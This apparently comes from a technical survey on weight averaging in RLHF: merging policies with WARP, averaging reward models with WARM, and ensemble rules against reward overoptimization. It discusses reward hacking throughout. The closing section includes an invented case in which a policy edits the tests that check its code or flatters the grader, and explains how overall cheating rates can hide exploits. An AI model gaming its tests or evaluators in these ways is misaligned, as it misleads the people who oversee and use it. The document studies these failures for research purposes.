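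$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta, \qquad \mu = 0.01.$$

A policy that moves steadily stays about 100 steps ahead of this average. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but it no longer limits how far the policy gets from the start. (The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested do much the same in jumps.)

The second stage merges policies from separate runs. The runs share a starting point $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and a reward model, and differ only in the order of the prompts. For two runs with task vectors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ at an angle $\Omega$, spherical interpolation (SLERP) gives

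$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2.$$

WARP applies this formula to each of the network's 28 layers separately, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

In the third stage, the merged policy moves part of the way back:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}.$$

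With $\eta = 1$ the merged policy is unchanged, and $\eta = 0$ gives the starting policy. The procedure can then repeat, starting from the policy at $\eta = 0.3$.

### How far the merged policy ends up from the start

If two task vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle $\Omega$, their plain average has length $\cos(\Omega/2)$. This length is 1 if they point the same way, 0.87 at 60 degrees and 0.71 at a right angle. For $M$ perpendicular task vectors of length 1, the squared length of the average is $M \times (1/M)^2 = 1/M$, so the length is $1/\sqrt{M}$. In that case, averaging four policies halves the distance from the start, and averaging ten cuts it to about a third.

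The task vectors in WARP were close to perpendicular, even though the runs used the same reward model and prompts. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles between 40 and 80 degrees. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because each policy in reinforcement learning trains on its own responses. A plain average of two such policies is nearly 30% closer to the initial weights than the policies themselves are.

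Spherical merging keeps the length. At a right angle both coefficients are 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the merged task vector has length $\sqrt{0.5 + 0.5} = 1$. But the two coefficients now sum to 1.41, so in terms of full weights

$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = 0.71\,\theta_1 + 0.71\,\theta_2 - 0.41\,\theta_{\text{init}}.$$

The starting model has a negative coefficient, so spherical merging amounts to taking the plain average and then moving 41% farther from the starting model in the same direction.

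Suppose the proxy reward rises linearly in this region and each policy gained 1 point by moving a distance of 1. The plain average gets half of each gain, for a total of 1 point, at a distance of 0.71. A single policy scaled back to that distance would keep 0.71 points. The spherical merge gains 1.41 points at a distance of 1. At any given distance, then, merging two perpendicular policies gives 41% more proxy reward than using one of them. Real rewards level off, so the advantage should be smaller in practice.

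The same arithmetic applies to errors in the reward model. If both policies got half of their gain by exploiting the same flaw, the merged policy also gets half of its larger gain from that flaw.

In the experiments, spherical merging raised the proxy reward above that of either original policy and slightly raised the KL divergence from the starting model. Plain averaging mainly lowered the KL and had less effect on the reward. As more policies were merged, up to five, spherical merging raised the reward further and plain averaging lowered the KL further. Averaging can therefore weaken or strengthen optimization, depending on which averaging formula is used.

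### What happened to Gemma

Ramé and colleagues used Google's open Gemma 7B model and trained each policy for 9,000 steps in the first round. With the usual fixed reference, results depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the KL rose to 200 within about 1,000 steps. A strength of 0.1 held the proxy reward at around −0.62, and 0.01 let it reach about −0.46. With the moving reference and a strength of 0.1, the reward went higher still and was at least as high as in the other runs at any given KL.

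Merging two policies and varying $\eta$ from 1 to 0 then gave policies with more proxy reward at each KL than either training run. Repeating the procedure improved this trade-off in each of five rounds, though by less each time.

But these rewards came from the same reward model that the policies had trained on. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available, so they had no larger gold model to check it against. They acknowledge that it approximates human preferences well only near the starting model and that a policy can hack it farther away. A better trade-off could therefore mean that the answers are better or that the policy exploits the reward model more efficiently.

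Some independent evidence comes from comparing the policies' answers with those of other companies' models on new prompts. A slightly better answer scored 0.5, a better one 1 and a much better one 1.5, with negative scores for worse answers. The step counts below are totals for both policies across all rounds so far.

| Policy | Training steps | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
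| One run, moving reference | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The scores stopped rising after the third round, while the proxy reward kept improving. This is what early overoptimization would look like, but the later changes are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the last two rounds were shorter. The largest improvement came from the first merge, which also doubled the amount of training.

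The one clear sign of reward hacking was answer length. Reward models often score longer answers higher, and third-round policies wrote longer answers than first-round policies *at the same KL*. So repeated merging didn't remove this bias, and policies with the same KL didn't necessarily exploit the reward model to the same degree. Subtracting a small length penalty from the reward made a policy's answers much shorter, and merging that policy with one trained without the penalty also reduced the bias.

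The third-round policy scored higher than the released Gemma 7B 1.1 on both GSM8K (66.8% versus 55.6%) and MATH (31.0% versus 25.6%), though the two models were trained differently.

### Does a moving reference hold the policy back?

In Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, a moving reference goes into GRPO, along with a theory of how the policy and its reference move together. A one-weight version is enough to show the difference from a fixed reference. Let the reward push the weight forward by $a$ at every step, and let the KL penalty pull it back by $k$ times its lead over the reference. Once the lead settles, its size and the policy's speed are

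$$\text{lead} = \frac{a}{\mu + k}, \qquad \text{speed} = \frac{\mu a}{\mu + k}.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$ and $k = 0.04$, the policy moves at a fifth of its unpenalized speed. After 1,000 steps it has gone a little over $200a$ and is still moving, whereas with a fixed reference it would stop at $a/k = 25a$. A moving reference therefore delays overoptimization but can't prevent it on its own.

Averaging may still be useful when the reward is reliable. Zhang and Ba trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. Adding a moving reference to GRPO raised its average accuracy over seven sets of questions from 31.2% to 34.8%. Accuracy reached 42.3% when they also computed the KL more precisely, using the probabilities of the 32 most likely next tokens instead of only the sampled one. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.3% to 52.8%.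 Their version of WARP reached only 10.6% on the search task. They attribute this to how it applies the KL penalty, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens and which they consider a poor fit for long chains of reasoning.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) had already applied moving references to preference training, using DPO and two related methods. One version blends the policy's weights into the reference after each step, and worked best when the policy's share was 50% to 60%. At 50%, the reference trails the policy by only about one step. The other version periodically copies the policy into the reference, and did well with a copy every 512 steps. This version involves no averaging, so at least some of the benefit comes from moving the reference.

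Updating the reference policy during training can reduce overoptimization, even though it loosens the tie to the starting policy. DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely, which shifts probability to responses outside the data. The proposed explanation is that the loss flattens as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, making this shift hard to reverse, and that updating the reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, updating the reference moved probability back to the preferred responses. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the best version of the method beat ordinary DPO by 9.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

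### Merging the policy's own past

Iterative DPO trains in rounds. The current policy writes new responses, a judge ranks them, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, replaced that reference with a merge of all the policies so far. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on preference pairs, with 10% of the labels reversed at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's, in per cent:

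| Reference for later rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Plain average of past policies | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Average with learned coefficients | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

The late decline disappeared with averaging. It seems to come from the label noise, since ordinary iterative DPO had no late decline when all the labels were correct. Averaging with learned coefficients still scored higher with correct labels, at 70.8% versus 63.9%. With half or more of the labels reversed, none of the third-round policies clearly beat the starting model.

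An averaged reference is also an older one. If every round moved the policy one unit in the same direction, the mean of the start and the first two policies would sit at 1, while the usual reference for the third round would sit at 2. Averaging therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and a stronger penalty might have worked equally well. This effect can't explain the whole result, since the learned coefficients beat the plain average by almost 5 points. Fu and Xue also report scores from a "gold" reward model, but the same model had ranked the responses used for training, so it isn't an independent check.

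A merge of past policies can also serve as a teacher. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on a card game in which it had to read four cards from an image and combine them to make 24. After each update, the method merged all the earlier checkpoints with TIES and rewarded the agent for reasoning to which the merged model assigned high probability. The agent won 53.5% of its games, compared with 44.5% when GPT-4o corrected its reasoning instead. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reduced the win rate from 22.0% to 3.5%.

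Wei and colleagues call the teacher's reward almost unhackable, because the KL divergence is lowest when the agent matches the teacher exactly. But they had to estimate the KL from samples, and negative estimates would have rewarded the agent for something other than agreement, so they set those to zero. The experiment shows that a merged teacher can prevent collapse, but the main reward in this game came from winning, so it doesn't test a reward with systematic errors.

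### Averaging to recover lost skills

RLHF can make a model worse at things it could do before, which developers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured this in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They repeatedly sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved and then declined.

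They then tried to recover these skills by interpolating between the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

This method is the third stage of WARP with only one policy. For a given reward, it preserved more skill than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. A KL penalty, tested with PPO, also did worse. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF did worse on two of three groups of tests, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

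They explain this with a simplified model in which each network relies on many weak features, any of which may fail. An averaged network has more features to rely on when some fail, which helps most where two tasks use similar features. They expected the early layers, which deal with basic properties of language, to use similar features across tasks. In line with that, interpolating only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the other skills.

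The final method divides the layers into three groups and searches for the three coefficients that give the highest reward, while keeping the mean coefficient fixed. With nine groups, the search reached a higher reward but the model's reading comprehension got worse, so even nine coefficients were apparently enough to overfit the reward a little.

The three-group version also did well with a judge that had played no part in the search. For Zephyr-7B-β, an openly available model trained with DPO, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its scores on reading, common sense and translation rose slightly. For a second Zephyr model, the win rate barely changed, at 11.3% before and 11.5% after. (They recommend $\alpha = 0.2$. As the formula is printed, that would undo four fifths of RLHF, so 0.2 may really be the share of the *earlier* weights.)

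In *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team describes averaging models before RLHF instead of after it. The team had trained one of its models to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning. When RLHF began, the answers suddenly became much shorter, and the reward fell sharply before slowly recovering. The team remedied this by averaging the reasoning model with an instruction-following model, then averaging the result with the original pretrained weights.

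Over nine benchmarks, the reasoning model scored 53.6 before RLHF, 51.5 after ordinary RLHF and 55.2 after RLHF from the averaged start. The whole loss from ordinary RLHF came from Arena-Hard, where the score fell from 34.6 to 16.0, compared with 35.9 after RLHF from the averaged start. Here, averaging gave direct optimization a better starting point, and PPO still produced the final policy.

### A comparison at equal distance

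Interpolating towards the start works well with just one policy, so an experiment on averaging several policies has to show that it does something more. A calculation with the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison could be. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that the gold score peaks at a KL of 7.4, and suppose that every policy has trained past the peak to a KL of 25. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance in weight space, so averaging $M$ perpendicular policies divides the KL by $M$. (In the Gemma experiments, KL grew almost in proportion to $\eta$, so this is only a rough guide for large changes.)

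| Policies averaged | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.11 |

Averaging two or four policies seems to correct overoptimization. Since the curve assumes that the gold score depends only on the KL, stopping a single run at a KL of 6.25 would also gain 1.35, with less than a quarter of the computation. Averaging 16 policies undoes too much of the training. If the policies had not yet reached the peak of the curve, averaging even two would lower the gold score.

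A fair test would therefore go like this:

1. Average the policies and measure the KL from the starting model.
2. Bring a single policy to the same KL in three ways: by stopping it earlier, by interpolating its weights towards the start, and by training it with a stronger KL penalty.
3. Score all four policies with people, or with a reward model that had no part in training.

If the average performs best, averaging must have improved the direction of the update, because all four policies are equally far from the start. The comparison should also give the single policy as much computation as the average, for example by choosing the best of several runs.

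The experiments on flawed or noisy preferences each cover part of this test:

| Study | What it averages | Compared at equal KL? | Independent score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | Separately trained policies | Yes, with all three kinds of single policy | Only in comparisons that didn't match KL |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | The reference | Yes, with a fixed reference | Yes, GPT-4 |
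| Lin and colleagues | One policy and its start | No, they compared skills at equal reward | GPT-4, but only against the original policy |
| Fu and Xue | The reference | No | Yes, GPT-4.1 nano |

Ramé and colleagues came closest to testing this for averaged policies. They interpolated policies towards the starting model, and the gain in reward at a given KL was much smaller for a single policy than for a merge of two. Averaging four checkpoints from the same run before interpolating didn't help. Merging separate runs therefore does more than shrink the update, as the linear example predicts. But this comparison used the training reward, and Gao and colleagues found that a policy can have a higher proxy reward at the same KL with no gain in gold score.

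Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4 as an independent judge on 150 provocative prompts. At the same KL, it rated policies trained with a moving reference higher than those trained with a fixed one on qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. This is evidence that a moving reference can reduce overoptimization in DPO, but they did not test averaged policies.

So it may still be that averaging policies limits overoptimization only by keeping them closer to the start. Someone could settle this with existing methods by repeating the comparison between one policy and two merged ones, using a smaller reward model for training and a larger, held-out one to score the results.

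## Does averaging reward models make the reward harder to exploit?

Averaging policies leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. Averaging reward models changes the score the policy trains on, so it could remove some mistakes before a policy finds them. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues build the averaged reward model in three steps:

1. Take a language model already fine-tuned on example summaries, give it a last layer that outputs a score, and train only that layer.
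2. Fine-tune several copies of the whole network on the same preference pairs, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). Some copies start from earlier checkpoints of the summary training.
3. Average the copies' weights.

The copies were linearly connected in tests on new comparisons, as expected from their shared pretraining. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the same in *Merge and Guide* for value models, which steer a language model while it writes. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run worked less well, because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

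### Training a policy against the average

The task was summarizing Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people, and the reward models were much smaller. Ramé and colleagues trained ten, ranked them by accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar models, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. (As with greedy soups, this selection is a small optimization of its own.)

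A control reward model, which was larger than the reward models used in training and had different pretraining, scored each policy throughout training. With a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. With an averaged reward model, it rose higher and collapsed later, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on the six-model average won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single model.

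PaLM-L, which produced the labels, also judged those comparisons. They are therefore a suitable test of whether the policy matched the labeler's preferences, but any bias in those preferences counts as quality.

Using all ten reward models delayed the collapse further without raising the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four were less accurate. The best KL penalty was also weaker with WARM than with one reward model, so the policy could safely move farther from its starting point.

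This evidence is better than any for averaged policies. The control reward, which came from a model not used to train the policy, was higher at the same KL divergence, so the gain didn't come only from staying close to the initial policy.

There is less evidence comparing weight averaging with prediction ensembling. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues used only two reward models in the ensembles they trained policies against. These ensembles did worse than the weight average of the same two models, but it is unknown how an ensemble of six would have done.

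### Fewer memorized mistakes

Weight averaging and ensembling gave nearly the same accuracy when the labels were clean, as expected from the approximation for networks with similar weights. To find a difference between the two methods, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and trained new reward models on the altered data.

The weight average agreed with wrong labels in the training data less often than the ensemble did, and less often than the two original models did on average. Linear mode connectivity therefore fails on these examples, which is what a developer would want. The weight average was also slightly worse on training pairs with correct labels. On new comparisons, it matched or beat the ensemble. Its advantage was clearest on summaries from unfamiliar models, though in the main example that advantage was less than a percentage point.

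So the weight average had memorized fewer of its training labels, both correct and incorrect. An ensemble doesn't reduce memorization as much, because if both members have memorized the same wrong label, their mean score reproduces it.

### Why rare features fade faster

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified two-layer reward model. The first layer detects features of a response, such as its accuracy or length, and the second turns them into a score. If a training run learns feature $j$, both layers have a weight of 1 for that feature, and otherwise both have 0. The feature's influence on the score is the product of the two weights.

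Suppose $k$ of $M$ runs learn a feature. An ensemble averages the products, which are 1 in $k$ runs and 0 in the rest, so the feature's influence is $k/M$. Weight averaging first averages each layer, giving $k/M$ in both, and the influence is

$$\frac{k}{M}\times\frac{k}{M} = \Big(\frac{k}{M}\Big)^2.$$

With many runs, $k/M$ approaches the probability $p$ that a run learns the feature. The ensemble then scales the feature by $p$, and the weight average scales it by $p^2$.

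Take a quirk that one run in five learns, real quality that nine in ten learn, and a bias towards long answers that every run learns:

| Feature | $p$ | Ensemble | Weight average | Relative to quality, ensemble | Relative to quality, weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Real quality | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length bias | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

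Weight averaging nearly removes the quirk, but it makes the length bias stronger relative to quality. With $L$ layers instead of two, the weight becomes $p^L$. For $L = 4$, the quirk's influence falls to 0.002 times that of quality, while the length bias's influence rises to 1.52 times that of quality.

The weight-averaged influence also depends on the number of runs, $M$, and its expected value is $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$. With two runs, the quirk's influence is 0.12 and quality's is 0.855, a ratio of 0.14. Most of the benefit over an ensemble therefore requires more than two models, which fits the better results with six.

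The derivation simplifies real networks. It assumes that features are unrelated, that runs independently learn each feature either completely or not at all, and that a feature sits in the same place in every run. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share most of their features and differ in degree, so the gap between the two methods is probably much smaller than the gap between $p$ and $p^2$.

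The formula also doesn't depend on whether a feature is good. If only one run in five learns to detect subtle factual errors, weight averaging suppresses that skill as much as it suppresses the quirk.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM on a bias that all the reward models shared, and policies picked up the bias faster with WARM than with two other reward models designed to resist hacking.

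### Cautious ways to combine scores

A prediction ensemble keeps its members' separate scores, so a developer can combine them in ways other than taking the mean. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean with two pessimistic rules. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a chosen multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

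Suppose five reward models score two responses. The honest response gets 1.8 from all five. The hacked response exploits an error in one model and gets 6 from it, but gets 1 from each of the other four. If we average the scores, the hacked response wins with a mean of 2.0. If we take the lowest score, it loses with 1. If we subtract half the variance from the mean, it also loses, because its variance is 4 and its final score is 0.

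Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one expression. For $k$ reward models it is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of the expansion in $1/\beta$ gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. At $\beta = 1$, the hacked answer scores 1.22 by the full expression but 0 by the shortened one, lower than any reward model rated it. When one score is far from the rest, the uncertainty-weighted rule can therefore be more pessimistic than the worst case.

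Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward method with five small reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-$N$ sampling of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell at the end when they averaged the models' rewards, but not when they used either cautious rule.

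Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which constrained the policy and considerably lowered its gold reward.

They also tracked how much the reward models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when disagreement reduced the reward. The policy trained on the mean had apparently found responses that some of the reward models overrated, like the hacked answer above.

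WARM gives up this option, since a single averaged network returns one score and no measure of disagreement. But the cautious rules also have a problem, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. One model might score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than another does. This wouldn't change how the mean ranks the responses, because each gets the same addition. But the minimum would almost always come from the lower-scoring model, so the other would rarely affect it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues fixed this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the scores of the two responses in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

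### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined where an ensemble's diversity comes from. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for every task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The five members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pretraining run, while each of the five members of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different run.

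The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training source. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model was used to select responses, its choices scored well with models from the same pretraining run and markedly worse with models from other runs. More than half the time, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses out of the same 16.

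Shared pretraining therefore brings shared errors, and the ensembles reflected this. With best-of-$N$ sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one this often:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3 |
| Mean of a fine-tune ensemble | 87.3 |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 90.0 |

Pretrain ensembles also did best in reinforcement learning. Each policy was trained roughly to convergence at a set KL penalty strength. When a weaker penalty let the policy move farther from its starting point, the larger reward model's score often fell if the policy had been trained with a single reward model or a fine-tune ensemble. With a pretrain ensemble, the score fell only at the smallest size. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference data, and evaluation by a separate language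 model showed more reward hacking.

This is a problem for weight averaging, which only works on networks that share a starting point. Averaging five T5 models pretrained from different random weights would almost certainly produce a useless model, so WARM can use only the less diverse kind of ensemble. Starting the copies from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run adds some variety, but they still share the same pretraining.

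Even pretrain ensembles could be exploited. Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviors that grew during training because every member rewarded them. The share of the assistant's answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to avoid errors by writing very short summaries with few numbers.

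The members agreed about these responses, so a cautious rule would have lowered their scores very little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree mostly about responses of similar quality. Optimization takes the policy far from the reward models' training data, where they all extrapolate in the same direction.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the plain mean was usually at or near the top, and using the lowest score did worse than the other rules, though cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with their smaller reward models. These results seem to conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who tested different conditions. Coste and colleagues selected from as many as 12,500 responses and added artificial label noise, while Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 and added no noise. Caution probably helps when the reward models are unreliable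 in different ways and the optimizer searches hard enough to find responses that fool one of them.

### How many models is an ensemble worth?

Let each of $J$ reward models have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the average correlation between two models' errors be $\rho$. The error of their mean then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

With $\rho = 0$, averaging five models cuts the variance to a fifth of its original value. With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five models cuts it only to 0.6 of its original value, averaging ten cuts it to 0.55, and adding more never brings it below 0.5.

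Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to best-of-$N$ sampling. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution with variance $v$, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, not counting any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $v = 1$, the limit is 3.7 points. Averaging five models with $\rho = 0.5$ lowers it to 2.9, and averaging infinitely many would lower it to 2.6.

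Disagreement between the models measures only the part of the error they don't share. With five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$, independent errors give an average disagreement of 0.8, and the mean's error has a variance of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average disagreement falls to 0.08 and the variance rises to 0.92, so disagreement can be lowest when the mean is least reliable.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the models share, a counterpart to Moya and colleagues' result about training logs. If every model gives long answers an extra point, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were a point better.

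They estimated that four real judge models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another learned judge, whose random mistakes look like errors the four share, so the true number may be higher. In a separate test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the best single judge for 7.5% and the cautious rules for 10.8%. Neither the best single judge nor the cautious rules differed clearly from the mean, but only 3% of the answers were correct, so there were few correct ones to pick.

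Suppose a policy maximizes the mean of $n$ reward models minus a KL penalty. A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that if the models' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable with that penalty as $n$ grows. The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many models. The theorem assumes that the models come independently from the same training process, that all rewards are bounded, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum.

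If the errors don't average out to zero, the policy converges just as reliably to the optimum of the *biased* mean. Say response A is really 1 point better than B, but reward models overrate B by 2 points on average, and each model's estimate of the gap has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A single model then has a 31% chance of correctly ranking A above B, but the mean of 16 models has only a 2% chance, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes offsets the bias.

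The guarantee can also be very loose, because it contains a constant that, in the worst case, grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. With rewards between −1 and 1, the constant's upper limit is about 7 at a penalty strength of 1 and nearly 5 billion at 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, and the theorem covers averaged scores, not averaged weights.

Averaging reward models can help even if each one is biased, as long as their biases cancel. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image editing, one reward model favoured bright, vivid, complex pictures and another favoured the opposite. Training on an ensemble produced pictures in between and gave the best results on the benchmarks. Averaging doesn't remove a weakness that all the evaluators share. When *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model against several evaluators,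 the reward was smoother than with one, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

In a more recent method, *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) aim to get diversity from a single training run. They make eight copies, called experts, of each feed-forward layer in a language model. One, the shared expert, is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these supply the rest. After training the model on preference pairs, Fu and Xue average the eight experts' weights back into one layer, keeping 75% for the shared expert and tuning the other seven coefficients on 1,000 preference pairs.

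The merged reward model takes about 382 milliseconds to score a batch, the same as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four takes 1,544. Training it takes about twice as long as training an ordinary reward model, and half as long as training the ensemble.

They trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the policy trained with the merged reward model won and lost. The rest were ties.

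| Reward for the opposing policy | Four experts chosen per token: won / lost | Six experts chosen: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 30.6 / 23.9 | 36.4 / 21.3 |
| Ensemble of four, mean | 11.8 / 17.1 | 22.0 / 17.6 |
| Ensemble of four, lowest score | 27.0 / 9.6 | 28.3 / 11.5 |
| Ensemble of four, uncertainty-weighted | 16.5 / 9.6 | 23.9 / 13.7 |

The six-expert version clearly beat the ordinary reward model but only narrowly beat the mean ensemble, and the four-expert version lost to the mean. The mean was the hardest ensemble to beat, as one might expect without deliberately mislabelled data, although Fu and Xue otherwise broadly followed the method of Coste and colleagues.

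All these reward models were rather weak. On a public set of helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary one matched people's preferences 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the six-expert one matched them 57.6% of the time. The policy trained with the six-expert model beat the starting model in 36.4% of comparisons and lost in 29.3%, so reinforcement learning improved the policy only slightly.

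Fu and Xue also compared their method with WARM, which averaged three reward models. Their method's four- and six-expert versions generally reached higher gold scores, but they did not compare the answers head to head. The gold model had learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the biases it was supposed to detect. Even by its scores, the policies trained with merged reward models got worse after their peak, though they stayed well above the policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

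It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from averaging. When Fu and Xue gave the shared expert only 10% of the weight, which makes the merge close to a plain average of all eight experts, the training reward climbed late in the run while the gold score fell. A weight of 75% produced the highest peak in the gold score, but the score then declined. A weight of 50% produced the highest gold score at the end of training. At both of these weights, the shared expert supplies at least half of every merged layer, so much of any bias it has could pass into the merged reward model.

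## Does averaging remove reward hacking or hide it?

A drop in measured cheating after averaging several policies can mean any of three things. Averaging has *removed* an exploit if the averaged policy uses it less on every kind of prompt than an equally useful unaveraged policy does. It has *delayed* the exploit if more training brings it back. It has *hidden* the exploit if the policy still cheats on some kinds of prompt, or in ways the evaluator doesn't recognise.

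The policies being compared have to be equally useful, because moving a policy all the way back to its starting point would also stop it from exploiting the reward. An exploit can also return later, since averaging policies doesn't change the reward they trained on. When Ramé and colleagues averaged reward models instead, the policies trained against them still collapsed, but later than others.

### How an overall rate misleads

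Suppose prompts of type $t$ make up a share $p_t$ of a test, and the policy uses the exploit on a fraction $h_t$ of them. The overall rate is then

$$H = \sum_t p_t h_t.$$

A test on randomly chosen prompts estimates $H$, but removal is a claim about every $h_t$. Here is an invented example in which the exploit is to edit the tests that check a program, or to flatter the grader when there are no tests to edit:

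| Kind of prompt | Share of the test | Single policy cheats | Averaged policy cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10% | 0% |
| Coding with editable tests | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 100% | 11.8% | 2.0% |

Averaging has cut the overall rate of cheating by 83%, but the policy still cheats every time it can edit the tests. A developer who checks 50 random prompts has a 36% chance of seeing no cheating. A customer who uses the policy only for coding tasks where it can edit the tests would see cheating on every task.

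Exploits can also stay hidden because the evaluator misses them. Suppose a single policy cheats on 20% of its responses and the evaluator catches three quarters of those, so the measured rate is 15%. If averaging mostly removes the cheats that the evaluator can recognise, the averaged policy might cheat on 16% of responses and get caught on a quarter of those. The measured rate would then be 4%, although the true rate would have fallen by only a fifth.

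### Exploits that only one run learned

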